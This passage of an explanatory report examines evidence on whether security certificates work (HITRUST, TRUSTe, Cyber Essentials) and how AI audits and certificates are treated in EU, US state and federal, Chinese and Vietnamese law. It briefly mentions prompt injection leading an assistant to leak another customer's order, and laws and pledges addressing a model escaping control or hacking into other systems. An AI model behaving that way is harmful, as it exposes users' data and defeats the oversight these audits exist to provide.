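Some evidence suggests that customers check certified suppliers less. In the Pye Tait Consulting survey, 48 per cent of certificate holders reported saving time on security checks when a potential supplier had the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, and 59 per cent when it had Cyber Essentials Plus. This is harmless if customers skip only questions about firewalls and updates, but skipping questions about prompt injection would be a mistake because the scheme's five controls were not designed to stop it.

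### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST, the American certifier whose AI scheme builds on its general security assessments, publishes a breach rate every year. According to its *2026 Trust Report*, 0.38 per cent of certified environments reported a breach in 2025, down from 0.59 per cent in 2024 and 0.64 per cent in each of the two years before. HITRUST compares this with surveys in which 40 per cent or more of companies report a breach, and suggests that certification like its own materially lowers the risk.

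This comparison is misleading because HITRUST counts only breaches in the certified environment, whereas the surveys cover the whole company. Suppose a firm runs ten similar systems and has a 4 per cent chance each year that attackers breach one of them. If it certifies one system and certification has no effect, that system has a 0.4 per cent chance of a breach. HITRUST could then report a breach-free rate of 99.6 per cent even though the firm was as exposed as before. The 43 per cent figure, from a British survey, also includes attacks that were not breaches.

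HITRUST contractually requires certified companies to report breaches, has assessors ask about them halfway through a two-year certificate, and searches public sources. This is more than most certifiers seem to do, but a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. HITRUST also sells the certificates, so it benefits from a low breach figure.

HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches that American companies reported to the government in 2025 and found none in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the sector HITRUST certifies. Suppose certification had no effect. If certified environments made up 2 per cent of the places where such a breach could happen, the chance of finding none among 50 would be 0.98^50, or 36 per cent. If they made up 10 per cent, it would be about 0.5 per cent.

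The improvement since 2023 may be real, but HITRUST's mix of customers has also changed. The share of new customers choosing its smallest assessment, which has 43 requirements, rose from 47.6 per cent in 2023 to 67.7 per cent in 2025. If these customers are mostly small firms that attract fewer attackers, the breach rate could fall without anyone's security improving.

HITRUST scores every assessment centrally, so it could produce much stronger evidence by comparing firms that barely passed with firms that barely failed. These firms are probably similar, so selection would be unlikely to explain a difference in their later breach rates. HITRUST would have to persuade the firms that failed to keep reporting their breaches.

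### When the wrong firms want the badge

Selection can also undermine a certificate. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared test results for about half a million popular websites with the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, two seals that sites display to reassure visitors about privacy. The results came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman served. Its software gave each site a new e-mail address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware.

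| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when the analysis controlled for popularity and type of address, and when it covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

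Seals can attract the sites that least deserve trust, a problem economists call adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal because visitors already trust it, but a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot. If the seal is easy to get, such sites will apply in large numbers. TRUSTe, which issued seals, relied mainly on sites' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything.

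Visitors may be slow to stop trusting such a seal. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those members had built. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate, because Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour.

Edelman also works out when a seal should increase a visitor's trust. Trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

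P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion when an early version appeared, saying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. These claims and the study's conclusion can both be true, since a site can correct its privacy policy and still send people too much e-mail. One certified site's offers brought 485 messages a week to a single test address.

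A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal never covered, since TRUSTe had no rule about the number of e-mails or spyware. Edelman answers that visitors care about those things and take the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers could misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

The BBBOnLine seal did better, but the numbers are small. A random group of 287 sites would include about seven untrustworthy ones, and would have roughly a 7 per cent chance of including three or fewer. People in the industry credited the seal's detailed checks, which included membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory complaints record. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

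### Which features go with better results

The evidence is strongest for specific technical controls, because Such and colleagues examined the controls directly instead of comparing firms that chose certification with firms that did not. A certificate that requires those controls gives a buyer some reason to expect that they are in place. But this evidence covers ordinary attacks on ordinary software, and no known set of five controls stops 99 per cent of attacks on AI assistants.

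The evidence for outside checks is weaker. BBBOnLine checked its applicants more closely than TRUSTe and had more trustworthy members, but the two organisations differed in many other ways. The same pattern appeared within the Better Business Bureau. Its other seal had some 50,000 members and less scrutiny of each, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal. But strict checks may have kept bad sites out without making any site better. Insurers could learn more by comparing claims at the two levels of Cyber Essentials, which differ mainly in outside testing.

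Certification also seems to work better when the certifier has something to lose. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it granted its seal, and it told users in its terms not to rely on that seal. Edelman suggests making such certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. The only randomised evidence here that auditors' incentives matter comes from the Gujarat trial, which concerned pollution, not security.

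These features often occur together, and only a few schemes have results to compare, so the evidence can't show how many incidents each feature prevents. It is still good enough to justify preferring a certificate with all of these features to one with none.

### What a study of AI certificates would need

None of these studies measured what happened after companies obtained an AI certificate. HITRUST says its AI certification uses "the same proven methodology" as its other certificates, but its published breach rate combines all certified environments. Good outcome data would be surprising this early, since ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023 and HITRUST launched its AI scheme in late 2024.

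An insurer or a large online marketplace could run a randomized trial to test whether certification reduces incidents. It would recruit AI assistant suppliers that want a certificate but do not have one, pay for a randomly chosen half to get certified now, and have the rest wait a year. Random assignment should spread careful and careless firms evenly between the groups. The researchers would compare incidents among all the firms offered certification, including those that started the process and gave up, with incidents among all the firms that had to wait.

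The number of firms needed depends mainly on how common incidents are. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of firms that have an incident without and with the certificate. If certification cuts the share from 4 to 2 per cent, each group needs about 1,140 firms. If it cuts a more common kind of incident from 20 to 10 per cent, about 200 are enough. The trial should therefore count fairly common events, such as fraudulent refunds, as well as rare disasters.

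Counting reported incidents could give the wrong answer, because certified firms may notice more of them. Suppose firms in the waiting group have 100 incidents and detect 40 per cent, while the certified firms have 60 and detect 80 per cent. The certified group would then report 48 incidents and the waiting group 40, so certification would appear to have caused eight incidents when it had prevented 40. To correct for this, testers who do not know which firms are certified should attack all the assistants in the same way, with the firms' consent, and record how many attacks succeed and how many the firms notice.

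Every firm in the trial would also have to report its incidents in the same form.

| What the report should contain | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Type of incident, such as prompt injection, poisoned data or a stolen password | A certificate may help against one and not another |
| Harm in money, records or people affected | One leaked order should not count as much as a million |
| The assistant's model, version, tools and permissions | Riskier products have more incidents whatever the certificate |
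| Number of conversations handled that month | Busy assistants offer attackers more chances |
| When the incident began, when the firm noticed it and who found it | Shows whether certified firms have fewer incidents or only find more |
| The certificate's scope and date, and whether the affected system was in scope | Separates a failure of certification from a failure outside it |

If 500 of the AI assistants in the trial run on the same model, one new attack may work against all of them in the same week, so the trial has far fewer independent cases than it has firms. Trials of ordinary firms have this problem to a lesser degree. To account for it, researchers should randomise separately among the customers of each model supplier and include several suppliers.

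Without a trial, researchers could follow firms before and after certification and compare them with similar firms that get certified later. They would have to be careful with firms that seek a certificate after a bad year, because many of these would have had a better year anyway, and researchers could easily mistake the improvement for an effect of certification. In the UK government survey, 43 per cent of organisations that had suffered an incident with consequences reported none at the next interview.

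Comparing incident rates could not show whether certification works for frontier developers, because there are too few of them and thefts of model weights are too rare, or too rarely discovered. Researchers could instead stage intrusions at each developer and measure how far the testers get and how long the security team takes to notice. The results would be evidence about defences rather than incidents, but a regulator could obtain them without waiting for a theft.

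## What legal weight should an AI certificate carry?

Nobody has yet shown that AI certificates prevent incidents, but legislators are already deciding how much a certificate or an audit should count in law. Suppose the shopping assistant leaks a shopper's order history, the shopper sues the firm that built it, and the firm shows the court a certificate. The court could ignore the certificate, weigh it with the other evidence, or presume from it that the firm took reasonable care. The law could also have barred the firm from selling the assistant without a certificate.

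### From a private badge to a legal duty

If certificates are voluntary and have no legal status, only buyers and insurers reward them. This suits an immature field, because a poor test does limited damage when nobody has to pass it. But the firms that most need an audit can skip it, and a shop's customers have no say in which certificate the shop asks for when it buys an AI system.

A court that treats the certificate as evidence can look at what it covers. If the auditor tested the assistant's database permissions a month before the leak, the certificate should help the firm, whereas one for the help desk should not. But the firm can't know in advance how much its certificate will help, so it has less reason to pay for a thorough audit.

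A presumption is more predictable. It settles the question in the firm's favour unless someone proves otherwise, so firms have a strong reason to follow the standard behind it. However, the burden of proof often falls on the person with the least information. The shopper cannot see the assistant's logs or test records, and so may lose even if the auditor missed an obvious fault.

The best argument for compulsory audits is that a firm may leave a risk unfixed because other people would bear most of the harm. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants governments to block the release of those that fail safety tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the essay alongside Anthropic's more cautious position of 2024, when the company expected testing to become a legal requirement but thought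 it was not yet obvious what the tests should be.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. This applies to security too. Even if a law requires a developer to hire an auditor, nobody has invented a reliable test for prompt injection that the auditor could use.

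Presumptions and compulsory certificates also give power to whoever writes the standard. Critics object that this lets private standards bodies write the law. Large companies can pay staff to sit on committees for years, but consumers and small firms rarely can, and people must pay to read many of the standards. The EU's Court of Justice has taken part of this objection seriously. In 2016 it held that a harmonised standard, which is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, forms part of EU law. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in free access to several such standards, in a case mostly about toy safety.

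Defenders reply that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules and would take even longer to revise them, and that the legislature still sets the goals. This argument works well for the dimensions of a plug but less well for AI, where a committee that decides how many attacks may succeed also decides how much harm other people must put up with. Legislators could make that decision themselves and ask the committee only how to measure the result.

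### How the EU's AI Act uses standards

The AI Act combines legal duties with a presumption. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety components of products like lifts. These rules cover a tool that scores job applications, like the one in the National Cyber Security Centre's example, but probably not the shopping assistant.

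The tool's supplier must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the tool, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. For recruitment tools, the supplier does this itself, and no outside auditor has to look at the tool at any point. The supplier checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it designed and monitors the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

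A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under EU law. For biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, the supplier may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the substitutes described below. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If a product already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, that assessment also covers its AI.

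A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product, compared with three years for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The supplier of a system that keeps learning therefore has a reason to describe future changes broadly.

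A supplier that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law. If the standards bodies do not deliver a suitable standard, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same effect, so private committees do not have complete control. The Act gives a similar presumption to systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme, but only for those of the Act's cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers.

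A certificate does not automatically protect a supplier when someone sues. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The directive has no matching presumption that a compliant product is safe.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

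The formal reason is that the EU has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard for the Act. A good substantive reason is that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, while the Act's high-risk requirements apply to each system. Another is that the standard lets the organisation measure risk against its own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

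For example, the supplier of the recruitment tool could make speed and accuracy its objectives, record some harm to rejected applicants in its impact assessment, and give that harm little weight. It might still obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the Act, it would have to reduce the risk to applicants to an acceptable level. The certificate can help the supplier show that it has working procedures, but no authority has to accept it as proof of compliance.

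The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to fill this gap. The draft prEN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it focuses on procedures, but these have to support compliance with the Act. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, tests before, during and after development, monitoring of systems in use, and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. A company that already runs an ISO/IEC 42001 system could reuse much of it, but would have to connect it to each high-risk product.

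The other draft, prEN 18282, is more relevant here because it covers cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, suppliers must have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't specify how many attacks a system must resist or what attack success rate is acceptable.

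Whether prEN 18282 should create a presumption will depend on how its final version handles that gap. If it required suppliers to limit what a system can do and to test those limits, an authority could reasonably presume that a supplier who followed it had taken sensible precautions. If it only required "appropriate" tests, a firm that barely tested its product might gain the same legal protection as one that tested thoroughly. Neither draft will create a presumption until it is finished and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

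Delays in writing these standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules. The Act's requirements for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 changes moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by older safety laws, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Suppliers have more time to prepare, but job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the protection.

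Until harmonised standards exist, developers of general-purpose models can instead use a code of practice, drawn up under Article 56, to show that they meet their obligations. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer of the most capable models writes its own framework and sets its own security goal, which must at least address insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This is a useful compromise because the developer chooses the controls but can't ignore the threat from its own employees.

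### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the developer's own framework

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these thresholds, whichever is later. The firm with the shopping assistant is far too small to be covered.

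Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident that involves a weapon of mass destruction, certain acts without human oversight (such as cyberattacks), or a model escaping control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights and takes account of national and international standards, but the law does not name a standard that the developer must meet.

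The auditor therefore checks the company against its own framework and the law's rules about having one. Suppose one developer promises to stop state hackers and falls slightly short, while another promises only to stop ordinary criminals and succeeds. The first developer would be more secure but could get the worse report, because the auditor would have to report its deviation if it was material and might find nothing wrong with the second.

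The auditor must meet stricter criteria. Besides being competent and having no financial ties to the developer, the audit firm must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, and its payment must not depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of everything it has to publish, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and ban copying. The report must describe material deviations, internal controls, the audit method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

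Within 30 days, the developer publishes the report with redactions and sends a copy to the state. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), notes that the law gives state officials no explicit right to the unredacted report. The law does exempt unredacted reports "in the possession of" officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Still, a developer could redact an important security finding, and the state might have to contest the redaction to see it.

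Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the state's AI safety law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That is about the same as Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for the price of a single audit at their second assurance level. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, although few large developers would want the publicity.

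The findings may matter more in court. Cooley (2026), another law firm, warns that audit reports could become evidence in lawsuits and "roadmaps" for regulators looking for weaknesses. It advises developers to consider which parts of the audit process they can keep legally privileged. Giving audits legal weight therefore gives developers who fear lawsuits a reason to want vague findings and to tell the auditor no more than they must.

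### California: how one bill lost its legal shield

California already requires large developers to publish a framework, but not to hire an auditor. On 9 September 2026, it added two laws about auditors. As legislators revised one of them, SB 813, they moved between different kinds of legal weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions.

| Version | Effect of an approved certificate or audit when someone sues over harm |
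|---|---|
| Early version | An affirmative defence: a developer could avoid liability by proving that its system was certified at the time |
| Amended version | A rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care |
| Final law | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The final wording is sensible while so little is known about what AI audits achieve. A careful developer can still show its audit to the court, and the injured person can respond that the audit left out the tool that caused the harm. The early version would have let the quality of the certificate decide the case before there was evidence that such certificates worked.

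The legislators also dropped a plan for common standards. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a commission to publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. Under the final law, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors propose their own metrics and methods when they apply for designation. Courts may have to work out which audits count, because the clause on lawsuits refers to standards "identified under this chapter", but the agency's main task is now to choose auditors.

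No company has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first register with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, state what they could not assess, and keep their evidence for ten years. They may not audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client within the past 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so a client could reward a lenient auditor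 with a job a week after it ends.

Before the bill passed, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She also feared that a registry would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a website that reports on public meetings. The objection has some force, since a shop owner may take a registration number for a sign of quality even though the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But a registry also lets the state remove dishonest auditors and lets clients' employees report misconduct, neither of which requires agreement on how to test a language model.

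### New York and the federal FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Cooley points out that it does not require an independent audit. State officials can ask whether a developer followed its framework, but they have no outside report to start from.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the approach that California began and New York and Illinois adapted. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. This produces evidence for later rules without writing today's methods into law. It works only if someone verifies the claims, and among the three states only Illinois makes developers pay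 an outsider to do so.

A bipartisan group in Congress wants to go further. Its FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of check, depending on the developer's size.

Large frontier developers (those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. Unlike Illinois, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework, so a developer could not pass by promising very little.

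Very large developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessments. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", regardless of what the developer had promised in its own framework. Every verifier would apply this standard, but each would propose its own methods for measuring whether a developer met it.

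Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, supports this combination because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers it to writing technical standards into law. Some in the industry disagree. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the discussion draft that preceded the bill. That draft called for audits and assessments twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

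The bill's common standard is less strict than it sounds. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $2,000 billion = $20 billion

so the model passes. Now suppose the developer could halve that chance for $1 billion. The measure would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, and many American courts would consider it careless to refuse such a bargain. Yet the model passes the bill's test without it. A developer could therefore have a favourable assessment and still have failed to take reasonable care, which is a good reason for courts not to treat the two as the same.

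The incentives for verifiers are better designed. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. It would have much more to lose than TRUSTe had when it issued privacy seals. But a verifier might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, and the threat of losing a licence works slowly when catastrophes are rare.

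The bill also deals better with stolen weights. In Illinois, a developer must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so officials would hear of a theft before anyone had used the stolen model to do harm.

According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. If Congress passed it soon, Illinois's audits might never begin. To prepare for a milder outcome, Illinois lets its agency designate federal rules that are at least equivalent. A developer that follows them then counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the state law.

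### The accord of September and December 2026

While the bill is pending, the White House has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In the accord of 29 September, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems or entering them in unintended ways.

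The accord contained no dates, as Stan notes, but the companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December, they are to hire their auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that an independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

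The published commitments do not include a common technical standard, so the auditors will mostly compare each company's models with its own intentions and internal standards. This is useful for detecting a model that escapes its restrictions but less useful for security, because a system can work exactly as intended and still be easy to steal from if its designers gave little thought to theft. The accord is voluntary, but the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

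| Law, bill or agreement | Must an outsider check? | What the check compares the company with |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | No, the supplier assesses itself | Common legal requirements; harmonised standards will be one way to meet them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Mainly the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | State law, using recognised standards where they exist |
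| New York RAISE Act | No | No audit |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, if passed | The developer's own framework, above a federal minimum |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of very large developers | Yes, if passed | A common goal, with methods proposed by the verifier |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | Mainly the company's own intentions and internal standards |

Only the EU is writing detailed common technical standards that are meant to have legal force, and it lets most suppliers assess their own compliance. Illinois requires an outside auditor but lets the developer write most of what the auditor checks. Buyers who see that a company "passed its legally required assessment" would have to know which kind of assessment it was.

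### China and Vietnam

China comes closer to a numerical pass mark. Its regulators' 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out detailed requirements for these assessments in a technical document, TC260-003. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed.

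TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable, so a service could pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. The provider may run the assessment itself or hire someone else.

This gives assessors a common, repeatable test, which ETSI's requirement to "withstand" attacks does not. However, "security" here includes political content, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights, and the questions mostly test what the service says. A chatbot could therefore score 100 per cent and still reveal another customer's order when it reads a hostile message.

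Cooley reports that Vietnam requires high-risk AI systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Lower-risk systems have lighter duties, such as transparency and incident reporting. Repeating the checks after changes addresses the weakness of yearly audits, if Vietnamese regulators define "significant" more clearly than ETSI defines a "major" update.

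### Would one country accept another's audit?

A supplier that sells in Europe, Illinois, China and Vietnam may face four sets of checks. Mutual recognition would let an assessment in one country count in another. The term can mean three different things, and the least ambitious has progressed furthest for AI.

Countries can recognise each other's auditors as competent. Accreditation bodies already do this for management-system certificates, but no government has to treat such a certificate as proof that a product is legal.

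A country can also let foreign bodies assess products against its own law. Article 39 of the AI Act allows this for bodies in countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU. A certifier in such a country could assess a local manufacturer's biometric system, which would save the manufacturer a second audit abroad. The certifier would still have to apply European requirements, so this only works once those requirements are clear enough for different certifiers to interpret them the same way.

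The most ambitious step is to accept another jurisdiction's rules as equivalent. A separate Illinois bill would let a developer meet its requirement for a safety and security protocol by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements under Article 56. That would be reasonable for a written protocol, since Illinois and the EU require similar documents. Accepting EU compliance in place of an audit would be harder to justify, because a developer can follow the European code without the yearly compliance audit that SB 315 requires.

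Today's laws generally require assessments that are too different for full recognition. An assessment of a recruitment tool under the AI Act concerns the rights of job applicants. An Illinois auditor looks for catastrophic risks, and a Chinese assessor counts unacceptable answers. A company could pass any one of these assessments and fail the other two, even if all three were done correctly.

The Common Criteria scheme for IT products suggests how far countries might recognize each other's AI certificates. More than 30 countries belong to its recognition arrangement, but they generally accept each other's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless they have agreed on a shared specification for that type of product. Governments want to examine the most sensitive products themselves. They would probably be at least as careful with frontier models, and few would let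 an auditor from a rival state inspect how a developer guards its weights.

Mutual recognition also makes the weakest supervisor more important. If ten countries accept each other's AI auditors and one of them never inspects its auditors' work, a company that wants an easy audit can hire an auditor from that country. The other nine would need a right to repeat some of the audits and to reject an auditor whose results the repeat audits did not confirm.

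Governments can reuse each other's audit evidence more easily than they can recognise each other's verdicts, because reusing evidence doesn't require them to agree on what risk is acceptable. California's agency must, as far as practicable, allow audits made for similar requirements to count under SB 813 if they meet its criteria. For example, an auditor in Dublin who has confirmed that an assistant can open only one shopper's orders could give the test records to an auditor in Sacramento. The second auditor could then repeat a few of the tests and concentrate on what California law adds.
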